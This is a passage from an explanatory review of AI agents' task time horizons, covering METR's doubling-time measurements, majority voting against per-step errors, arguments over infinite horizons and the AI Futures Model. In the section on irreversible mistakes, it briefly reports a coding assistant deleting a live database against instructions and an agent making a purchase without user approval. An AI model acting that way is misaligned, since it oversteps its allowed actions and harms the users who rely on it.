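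In another test, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and a reminder before every message prevented all of them. Serval found a single reminder after the first error less reliable. Five of the 15 affected runs never returned to the right count, and four returned to it but later went wrong again.

The reminders came from a program that had the correct count. Tests and error messages in software engineering are similar, because they come from outside the model and don't depend on its memory. This may be one reason agents do well on coding tasks. But a test suite won't show that an agent has built the wrong feature unless someone wrote a test for the right one.

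### Outvoting mistakes

An agent can also correct errors without recognising them, by doing each step several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose three attempts at a step each have a 1% chance of error, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Suppose an agent makes errors independently on 1% of steps, which gives it a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If it instead takes the majority of three independent votes at each step, its error rate falls to about 0.03% and its 50% horizon rises to about 2,300 steps, using three times the compute per step. When a single vote's error rate e is small, the majority's error rate is about 3e², so halving e makes the horizon four times longer instead of twice as long. If e halves every 7 months, the horizon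 of an agent that uses three votes throughout still grows exponentially, but it doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 7.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks, and six disks take 63 moves.

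Meyerson and colleagues called the model separately for each move, giving it the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini made an error on the order of once in 1,000 moves, which gives a horizon of roughly 700 moves without voting. With voting, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

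The calculation behind the result assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. If p is the chance that a single vote is right and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of two votes gives the system a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, while a lead of three gives it 99.9%. A lead of four would in theory be enough for a billion moves. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

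This weakens the link between the horizon and a falling per-step error rate e. If errors are independent and the right answer is the most common one, the budget is the only limit on the horizon, even if e stays the same. An exponentially growing budget would then pay for almost exponential growth in the horizon.

The experiment depended on several conditions. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so it didn't have to find one. Each call covered a single move, because under their formula the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. The system could compare answers exactly, since two moves are either identical or different. The position of the 20 disks contains everything the next call needs, which is rarely true of half-finished software.

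The votes also had to be nearly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. But in the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they tended to come from muddled reasoning. Around one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding the badly formatted and overlong replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

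The run is therefore good evidence that voting can remove random errors from a task that someone has already divided into tiny steps, but weak evidence about METR's horizons. A person who knew the strategy could take over at any move within seconds, while METR's long tasks are long because a newcomer would first have to understand what had already happened.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment. They ran enough parallel attempts with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to match the number of tokens used by written reasoning, but a majority vote improved the horizon only marginally. One likely reason is that the attempts shared a history, including any mistakes in it, whereas each call in the Hanoi experiment started from a short and almost always correct description of the puzzle.

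### Errors that every vote shares

Voting removes only the errors on which the attempts differ. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate, with every attempt making the same mistake on 0.1% of steps and the remaining errors being independent.

| Votes per step | 50% horizon if all errors are independent, in steps | 50% horizon if 0.1% of steps have a shared error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
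| 3 | 2,300 | 560 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 690 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 693 |

After five votes, almost all the remaining errors are shared across votes, so further votes help little. When the most common answer on a step is wrong, more votes make it more likely to be chosen.

Shared errors appear to be common when agents repeat whole tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed 106 business tasks on all 20 attempts, so voting among those attempts could not have solved them. METR's repeated runs also agree far more often than independent runs would. Neither result measures how often attempts share errors at individual steps, and an agent that fails a task every time may still do most of its steps correctly.

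Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote, or using different models, to make the attempts less alike. This should help with mistakes that a particular wording triggers. It won't help if all the models learned the same false information, or if the instructions are misleading. With misleading instructions, the error floor comes from the task and not from the agent.

The next model may no longer make the shared mistakes that limit voting, so that limit is not necessarily a permanent error floor. Horizons would stop growing only if some of the error persisted from one model generation to the next, and none of these experiments tracked shared errors across generations.

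### Wrong goals and mistakes that can't be undone

An agent that misunderstands its instructions can carry out every step correctly and still fail. How much this matters depends on whether it can happen once per task or repeatedly. A misreading that can occur only once per task limits how reliable an agent can be, but doesn't cap its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent misreads the goal of 10% of its tasks, whatever their length, and otherwise has a fatal error on 0.1% of steps. The misreadings shorten its 50% horizon from 693 steps to 588 and its 80% horizon from 223 to 118. Both still go to infinity as the per-step error rate approaches zero, but its 99% horizon stays at zero because it can never complete more than 90% of tasks.

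Recurring planning mistakes do cap the horizon. If an agent has to make one important decision every 100 steps and gets 10% of them wrong, its horizon is about 660 steps, even if it makes no other errors. Voting is less useful for such decisions because two good plans rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues also accept that choosing a plan may involve uncertainty that no amount of sampling removes. They had some early success with a system in which agents divide up the work themselves and vote on the division, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, where the answer is easy to check.

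Some mistakes can't be undone even if the agent notices them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's approval. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and one error in ten is either invisible to it or irreversible, its horizon can't exceed 693 steps, however good it is at correcting the others. Halving the error rate would still double that limit.

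These arguments show how a floor could arise, but not that e has reached one. METR's tasks require agents to plan and to notice mistakes without help, and the horizons on them have grown from minutes to hours, so planning errors must have become rarer too, or agents must have learned to recover from them. But past growth is poor evidence against a floor, because a floor barely slows the growth of horizons until e is close to it. The case for a floor seems strongest for tasks in which nothing outside the agent reveals a wrong decision until the end.

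### Has reliability kept up with average success?

If agents were becoming more reliable at every step, their results should also become more dependable in general. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group from the previous section, tested this on 15 models and two benchmarks, using twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets similar results and takes similar actions when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

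The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while average success improved noticeably more. The leading companies' models had similar scores.

This result is weaker evidence about per-step error than it may seem, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. Their measure of consistent outcomes takes an agent's success rate on a task, p̂, and calculates

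(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that always fails a task therefore gets the maximum score of 1, just like an agent that always succeeds, while one that succeeds half the time gets 0. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, its score would fall from 0.64 to 0, and if the rate then rose to 90%, the score would return to 0.64. The horizon formula, in contrast, depends only on the chance of a fatal error. That chance could keep halving while the Princeton score stayed flat, especially on tasks near the limit of what agents can do, where results are most mixed.

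The measures do affect how useful a long horizon is. An agent with a day-long 50% horizon is much more useful if its user can tell which half of the tasks it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues say that predictability and consistency need immediate work. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods for measuring reliability, similarly reports that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring whether an agent can recover. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between these failures, so a model whose horizon doubles may make fewer small mistakes but just as many disastrous ones.

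## December 2025 onward: Whether a human-level agent must have an infinite horizon

Some forecasters expect superexponential growth because they think an AI as good as people must have an infinite horizon. This argument doesn't involve per-step error, so studies of agents' mistakes can't settle the question by themselves. The AI Futures Project gave this reason in December 2025 for building superexponential growth into its new forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. It wrote that the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", but added that this was confusing and depended on how one interprets horizon lengths.

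### The argument

1. At some date there is an AI that completes the tasks skilled people can do, however long those tasks are, at least X% of the time.
2. Its X% horizon is therefore infinite.
3. A horizon with a constant doubling time is finite at every date.
4. So the horizon grew superexponentially at some point before that date.

Kwa and colleagues give this version in an appendix to METR's original paper, adding that the curve would reach infinity on the day the human-level system is deployed. They did not use the argument in their own forecast. In the same paper, a curve of this kind fitted the horizons measured from 2019 to 2025 poorly, while an exponential fitted them very well. The poor fit doesn't rule out the argument, because the trend could still bend upward later.

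Kokotajlo had put the idea more intuitively when METR first published its trend. He described an AI that does ten-year tasks almost perfectly but can't do 160-year tasks. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings to do them, which might take another two years. He found this implausible and thought that at some point an AI must jump the rest of the way.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an infinite horizon means being able to finish tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not being arbitrarily capable. One defender of the idea compared such an AI with a computer science graduate who never dies. The graduate could finish a thousand-year task in a thousand years, and an equally good AI could finish it too, given a proportional amount of time.

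This defence creates a problem for anyone who uses horizons to forecast the speed of AI research. A critic replied that on AI 2027's original curve, the horizon would grow by 100 orders of magnitude within nanoseconds at some point in 2029. If an AI takes correspondingly long to do such tasks, it can't finish them soon enough to speed up the next step of progress.

### The date of the bend

The first step assumes that human-level AI arrives. If exponential growth can't produce such a system, one could conclude either that growth will speed up or that the current trend doesn't lead to human-level AI. One forum writer thought the second more likely. Which conclusion to draw depends on how confident one already is that human-level AI is coming, and by when.

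The argument also gives no reason to expect human-level AI sooner. It implies that a horizon of a few years isn't enough to match people, so anyone who based a forecast on the exponential trend reaching that length should move the forecast later. Someone who never thought the exponential trend would suffice learns nothing new from it. Forecasting an earlier date requires a separate reason to expect faster growth, such as Lifland's claim that long tasks require few new skills.

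The argument also doesn't establish when growth becomes superexponential. If an agent's horizon is 5 hours at the start of 2026 and doubles every 7 months, it will reach about 42,000 working years at the start of 2040, after 24 doublings. If a system with an infinite horizon appeared a year later, growth would have been superexponential, as the argument requires, but only in that last year. Every horizon anyone could plausibly have measured would have been on the exponential part of the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had similarly conceded in their AI 2027 footnote that it was unclear how much the argument supported superexponential growth over the range they were forecasting.

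A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether the curve has to reach infinity. The reader argued that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 and then 10,000 without ever being infinite. The differences between those horizons would be real, but people would have trouble telling them apart, just as a weak chess player can't tell a program rated 3300 from one rated 3700.

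### People fail on long tasks too

METR measures an agent's time horizon at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, regardless of how often people succeed at the same tasks. If people fail more often on longer tasks, an agent could be as good as people at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

The human workers METR paid to attempt its tasks have a finite 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, because METR paid people for up to eight hours of work on a task and some quit early for easier money. But better-paid workers would also fail at some long tasks.

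The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because METR bases a task's length on the times of people who succeeded. One commenter gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove after many excellent mathematicians had failed. By METR's rule it would count as a seven-year task, yet hardly anyone could have done it in seven years, or in a lifetime. An AI that completed half of all ten-year tasks, measured this way, might already outperform the best experts.

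Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He concluded that a horizon can be defined in two ways. If it measures whether an AI does at least as well as people, the trend has to become faster than exponential before the AI surpasses them at every task length. If it measures whether the AI succeeds at all, a finite horizon of unknown length already matches the best people. He became less confident in the argument from definitions and more interested in whether doubling the horizon inherently gets easier as it lengthens.

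Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, objected to the idea of an infinite horizon because almost any complex system has some small chance of error. If an AI completes 99% of million-year tasks, it must complete a smaller share of ten-million-year tasks, since even a series of ten separate million-year tasks gives it ten chances to fail. At 99% each, it would complete all ten about 90% of the time, and its 50% horizon would be finite, at about 69 million years.

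The chance of completing a task is exp(−R), where R is the total risk the agent accumulates. The 50% horizon is infinite only if R stays below 0.69 however long the task is. With a constant hazard rate, R grows in proportion to task length and eventually passes any limit. Under the falling hazards that Hamilton fitted, R also passes any limit, but more slowly. R would stay bounded if, for example, an agent's risk were 10% in the first hour and halved in every later hour. The risks would add up to no more than 20%, and the agent would complete at least about 82% of tasks of any length. An agent might approach this if it kept getting better at catching its mistakes as it worked, but nobody has measured such a pattern.

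A forum writer added that METR's long tasks have more steps than its short ones and that their solutions are harder to see. More intelligence could remove the second obstacle entirely, and an AI might then improve very quickly on tasks it had failed for lack of understanding. Random slips would still limit the horizon. On this view, growth could be superexponential for a while without the horizon becoming infinite.

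### Measuring against people

An alternative is to define the horizon relative to people. A 2026 forum analysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, defines a model's human-relative horizon as the longest task length up to which the model succeeds more often than METR's workers did. On a graph of success rate against task length, this is the point where the model's curve crosses the human curve.

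The success curves for people and OpenAI's GPT-5 cross at about four and a half hours, although GPT-5's 50% horizon is only 2 hours 17 minutes. People do worse than GPT-5 on shorter tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The table uses METR's formula for the success curve, with a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a steepness β of about 0.55 for people. The GPT-5 column uses the β that makes the two curves cross at four and a half hours. The last column shows a hypothetical agent with the same β as people and a 50% horizon of 200 minutes.

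| Task length | METR's workers | GPT-5 | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 47% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 30% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 3% | 10% |

The hypothetical agent beats people on tasks of every length, so its human-relative horizon is infinite, but its 50% horizon is still 3 hours 20 minutes. The infinite-horizon argument is therefore valid for a human-relative measure, but it doesn't establish whether or when METR's 50% horizon would become infinite.

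The human-relative horizon also has a natural reason to reach infinity at a definite date. Write h and β for the model's 50% horizon and steepness, and h₀ and β₀ for those of people. The curves cross at the length t for which

ln t = (β ln h − β₀ ln h₀) / (β − β₀)

The denominator reaches zero when the model's curve becomes as flat as the human one. If the model also has a longer 50% horizon than people, it is better than them at every task length. The model's curve only has to match the steepness of the human curve, whereas an infinite 50% horizon would require a curve that doesn't fall at all.

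The analysis found that human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period. The author compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, using a test that penalizes the hyperbola for its extra parameter. For human-relative horizons, the test gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight. For METR's 50% horizons, it gave the hyperbola 45%, slightly favoring the exponential. These weights exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, the earliest models, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to which models are included.

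The result for Claude Opus 4.5 then showed how unstable the measure is. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's best model in the analysis. The difference came almost entirely from the slope of Opus 4.5's curve, which was nearly as flat as the human one, with a β of about 0.58 against 0.55. With these rounded figures, the formula puts the point where the curves cross at about 120 billion minutes. If Opus 4.5's β were 0.59, they would cross at about 830 million minutes, a length roughly 140 times shorter. No measurement of β is nearly precise enough for such horizons to mean much, and both curves are close to zero at these lengths.

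The choice of human baseline matters as much. METR's workers complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks on the fitted curve. If better-motivated people could complete 50% of them, Opus 4.5's horizon would shrink from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. Whether Opus 4.5 is better than people at practically every task length or only on tasks of about half an hour or less therefore depends on a human success rate that has not been measured.

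The projected date for surpassing people at every length moves much less. The hyperbola gave 2 September 2026 for METR's measured baseline, 28 December 2026 if people complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and 16 April 2027 if they complete 80%. The closeness of these dates supports the projection less than it seems to, because a hyperbola compresses large differences in horizon into a few months near its end, as AI 2027's curve does. Extending the trend in steepness directly gave a date of around 2029, with large error bars.

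Another forum user disputed that there was a trend in steepness, pointing out that among OpenAI's models the 50% horizon had been between 3.5 and 6.8 times the 80% horizon, with no consistent direction from one release to the next. The author replied that a regression on METR's published values found a noisy trend among those models. Better measurements of human performance would help more than another fit. Even those would cover tasks of at most a day or two, and comparing agents with people at every task length depends on extending the human curve far beyond that.

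### Flaws in the tasks

Flawed tasks can also make a horizon finite. Suppose 30% of tasks at every length are broken, for example because the scoring program rejects correct answers. Even a perfect agent then scores 70%, so it has no 80% horizon, but its 50% horizon is infinite. Misreading the goal, if it happens at most once per task, likewise rules out horizons at high success rates without capping the 50% horizon.

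Flaws that become more common with task length have a different effect. A longer task has more instructions that might be ambiguous and more parts that might be scored incorrectly. If each hour of human time added a 1% chance of a flaw that makes success impossible, a perfect agent would have a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. The table shows how an imperfect agent's horizon changes as its own hazard halves.

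| Agent's own hazard per hour | 50% horizon on sound tasks | 50% horizon if flaws add 1% per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| 5% | 14 hours | 12 hours |
| 2.5% | 28 hours | 20 hours |
| 1.25% | 55 hours | 31 hours |
| 0 | infinite | 69 hours |

The last column looks like results from an agent that has reached an error floor, but this agent keeps improving at the same pace.

METR checked that a person had completed each of its original tasks at least once, which rules out impossible tasks but not ones that depend on luck or a good guess. In one task, an agent had to search a folder of documents to answer a question about "the AR report", which was actually named "ARA report". OpenAI's o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed, and it succeeded 34% of the time. When Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names with meaningless ones and removed the phrase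 from the question, o1 searched more widely and succeeded 50% of the time, although people took more than twice as long on that version.

Some evidence suggests that such problems increase with task length. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear scoring or no way to check an answer. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and each additional feature went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. None of the tasks had more than 8 of the features, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. A capable agent could learn to deal with unclear goals, so a messy task isn't necessarily a defective one. But unclear goals make scoring harder to get right, and Kwa and colleagues expect that many realistic long tasks will need people to grade them.

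Hilton and one of AI 2027's forecasters discussed whether to count such flaws. The forecaster said he was not confident, but his best guess was that a human-level AI would have an infinite horizon on a version of METR's tasks without ambiguities or bugs. He thought forecasts should refer to that hypothetical version. On the actual tasks, he expected the horizon to level off at a finite value, as it would for people with unlimited time. In the same discussion, a METR researcher suggested that if some tasks turn out to be unreliable, METR could fit a curve whose maximum is below 100% or change its method.

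Hilton was willing to discuss an imaginary set with no bugs and tasks of every length, but his objection about reliability applies to that set as well. The forecaster agreed that this objection was the main argument against a horizon that becomes infinite in finite time, but he still found it hard to believe that at some task length an AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only 0.00001% of the time. He also suggested that the answer might depend on limits to cost or speed. Under such limits, an AI whose advantage over people is greatest on long projects might do no worse on them than on short ones.

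Neither side can test its claim, since nobody can build the imaginary task set. An infinite horizon on it would also help little in predicting the next measurements, because METR and other evaluators have to use real tasks, which have flaws.

### What the AI Futures Model does with the argument

The AI Futures Model keeps the form of AI 2027's curve and represents these considerations with one number, the ratio of the growth in effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon to the growth needed for the previous one. The default ratio is 0.92. At 1, the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does.

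If each doubling takes 0.92 times as much progress as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the progress needed for the first doubling. If every doubling takes the same amount of progress, that much progress would raise a 5-hour horizon to about 14 working years. At a ratio of 0.85, the horizon becomes infinite after less than seven times the progress of the first doubling, when the exponential curve would have reached only about three working months.

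People who changed this setting on the model's website reported large effects on the forecast date of superintelligence. The forecasters chose the faster settings in the table by hand to represent a scenario like AI 2027.

| Settings | Value of the number | Date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.92 | July 2034 |
| Default | 1 | After 2045 |
| Faster | 0.85 | December 2027 |
| Faster | 1 | November 2034 |

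Another user found that with a value of 1, AI would not fully automate coding until 2042. These are single runs by individual users, not the forecasters' own estimates. But they show that switching between a slightly superexponential and an exponential curve, with every other input held fixed, can move the forecast by seven years or more.

The AI Futures Project lists this setting and the effect of AI systems doing AI research as separate reasons the trend could bend upward. It also says the trend could bend downward if growth in compute, investment and staff slows. As in the AI 2027 model, runs with an exponential curve still include the speed-up from AI research, which helps explain how superintelligence can arrive in 2034 with the setting at 1.

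With a value below 1, agents automate coding earlier, so research also starts to accelerate earlier. The delay of more than ten years in the default settings therefore comes partly from the curve and partly from the later start of automated research.

The model doesn't need an infinite horizon to produce human-level AI. Like the AI 2027 model, it uses a finite threshold, which is the forecasters' guess at the horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. They use the idea of an infinite horizon only as a reason to choose a number below 1. Because METR's longest tasks take people roughly 16 hours, the threshold refers to a hypothetical extension of METR's task set. When a critic objected that such a prediction is hard to verify, one of the forecasters replied that he had allowed for the difficulty of making long tasks, partly by choosing a higher value for the number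 than he otherwise would have.

The model left Lifland with a wide range of dates for the full automation of coding. With his inputs, the median was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't include. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later because of the model, although his intuition was that full automation was no more than five years away.

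In February 2026 a researcher at METR, which had produced the trend, objected to giving this number so much influence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative to the AI Futures Model with 8 adjustable inputs instead of 33. The researcher noted that in the AI Futures Model, the assumption about successive doublings could by itself move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The researcher suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this number, and preferred to use rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research. One commenter welcomed the simpler approach but doubted that the speed-up could be measured much more precisely, and found the new model's high confidence that nearly all AI research would be automated before 2040 implausible.

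## 2026: Whether measured doubling times are really shortening

METR's measurements are the most direct test of whether horizons grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. Its published doubling times are shorter for more recent periods, but they come from a small number of models and very few long tasks, and METR has changed both its tasks and its method over time.

### The published doubling times

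METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues included OpenAI's o3 in a later version of their paper and estimated a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon of o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Among 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days.

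In January 2026 METR moved to its second set of tasks, TH1.1, which it describes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the first set. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
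|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

The three periods all end with the same models, so the rows are not independent evidence of a speed-up. Together they show that the trend is steeper for recent models. The TH1.1 figure for 2019 onward also depends on old measurements, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks.

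Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, although the two estimates use mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early values and higher recent ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

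### Comparing two periods

Comparing three models from METR's TH1.1 results gives a simple check on whether doubling times are shortening. GPT-4 (released March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had 320 minutes.

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the task horizon became 17 times longer in 23 months, which is 4.1 doublings, or 5.7 months per doubling. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it became 5.3 times longer in 9 months, which is 2.4 doublings, or 3.7 months per doubling.

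The apparent speed-up depends heavily on METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model between the two periods. If that figure is too low, growth looks too slow in the first period and too fast in the second. The figure's 95% interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true horizon were 91 minutes, the doubling time would be 5 months in both periods.

Combining the errors of all three models as if they were independent gives a doubling time between about 4.3 and 8.5 months in the first period and between about 2.4 and 8.5 months in the second. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because the errors are not independent. A set of unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. Even so, METR puts the usual error on a horizon at about a factor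 of two in each direction and says comparisons between models are only "a bit" more precise.

### Corrections to the newest horizons

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake in curve fitting that METR corrected in March 2026. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 3.7 to 4.3 months.

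Other choices matter more. METR tested them mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because it was then the closest model to the limit of the task set. Its corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours and says the apparent acceleration in the preceding months could be a statistical artefact.

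The table shows how some of METR's alternatives change the result. The last column gives the doubling time each implies since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, keeping that model's horizon at 60 minutes. This is a fair approximation because METR found that these adjustments had little effect on earlier models.

| Way of calculating Opus 4.6's horizon | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
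|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | 3.2 |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | 3.6 |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 3.9 |
| Using only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min | 4.0 |
| Private tasks and adjusted human times | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 |

The second row is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. METR's curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. When a model does fail a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter and its 50% point moves to longer tasks. METR has few tasks long enough to counteract this shift.

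The adjustment for human times matters because METR's estimates of those times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks rated longest have probably been overestimated, so horizons near the top come out too long. METR stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain, and for the frontier models of early 2026 it could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%.

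About 15% of the tasks are public, including five machine-learning research tasks. On one of these, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of task and that a handful of tasks can greatly change a model's horizon.

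Every adjustment in the table lowers the newest horizon and makes the speed-up smaller. None removes it, since even a doubling time of 4.7 months is shorter than the 5.7 months measured from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the remaining difference is well within the measurement error.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is that horizons follow one smooth superexponential curve, so doubling times have been shrinking all along and will keep shrinking. AI 2027 assumed such a curve for part of its forecast.

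The second is that growth switched from one exponential to a faster one, so the doubling time dropped once and then stayed at its new value. A possible cause is the heavy use of reinforcement learning, both for agent tasks and for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which companies began to release around the end of 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that the faster pace will give way to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute.

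The third possibility is that there was no speed-up, and the tasks or the analysis made steady exponential growth look as if it were accelerating. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, notes that 2025's leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in this range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also depends on the previous six years and on similar trends in other data. This supports exponential growth but doesn't show that the growth sped up.

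The table works out what the explanations predict, starting from a 5-hour horizon at the end of 2025. The rates are illustrative.

| Explanation | Next four doublings, in months | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 10% shorter | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 | 52 hours | about 2,100 hours |
| Lasting switch to a faster exponential | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 hours | 320 hours |
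| Temporary boost, then back to 7 months | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 28 hours | 98 hours |
| No speed-up | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 26 hours | 140 hours |

After a year the four horizons differ by at most a factor of two, which is the usual error on a single model's horizon. After two years they differ by a factor of about 20. Good measurements through 2026 and 2027 could therefore separate at least the first explanation from the rest, but they would need tasks that take people from 25 to several hundred hours.

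### What curve fitting can show

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Hilton, who also objected to the idea of an infinite horizon, argued that it is unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons more than about 5% of the weight. He thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, once AI systems speed up AI research, but that existing measurements provide almost no information about when or whether it will happen. He therefore argues against extrapolating the rate at which the trend has been getting steeper.

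His main reason is reinforcement learning. Companies spent little on it at first and could multiply that spending quickly, so early progress was fast. Once it costs about as much as older training methods, its compute can only grow as fast as theirs, and the trend should fall back towards the five-year one. Another new technique could produce another jump, but the shape of the present one doesn't show how often such techniques appear. The five-year trend is a better guide because it may already include earlier jumps.

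Hilton also expects exponential growth on theoretical grounds. An agent that practises tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so training it should take about twice as much compute. If compute grows exponentially, so should horizons. Fogelson and colleagues reached the same conclusion from scaling laws, but Hilton's argument predicts a faster rate because the horizon grows in proportion to compute instead of a small power of it.

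His own forecast extends the past year's trend to predict the horizon one year ahead, and the past five years' trend to predict it five years ahead. He expected this to do better than a superexponential fit, though with wide error bars.

One of AI 2027's forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data but still relied on the claim that long tasks need few new skills. Hilton likened this claim to arguing that chess programs should improve faster and faster as they master basic tactics, which has not happened. The forecaster thought the comparison was misleading because chess programs are far better than people and may be close to perfect play, whereas he was describing progress up to the level of the best people.

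A few months later, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves for model ability over time to the TH1.1 data. He used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. A quadratic curve is superexponential, a power law can be either faster or slower than exponential, and an S-shaped curve levels off.

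All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals for the 125-year dates.

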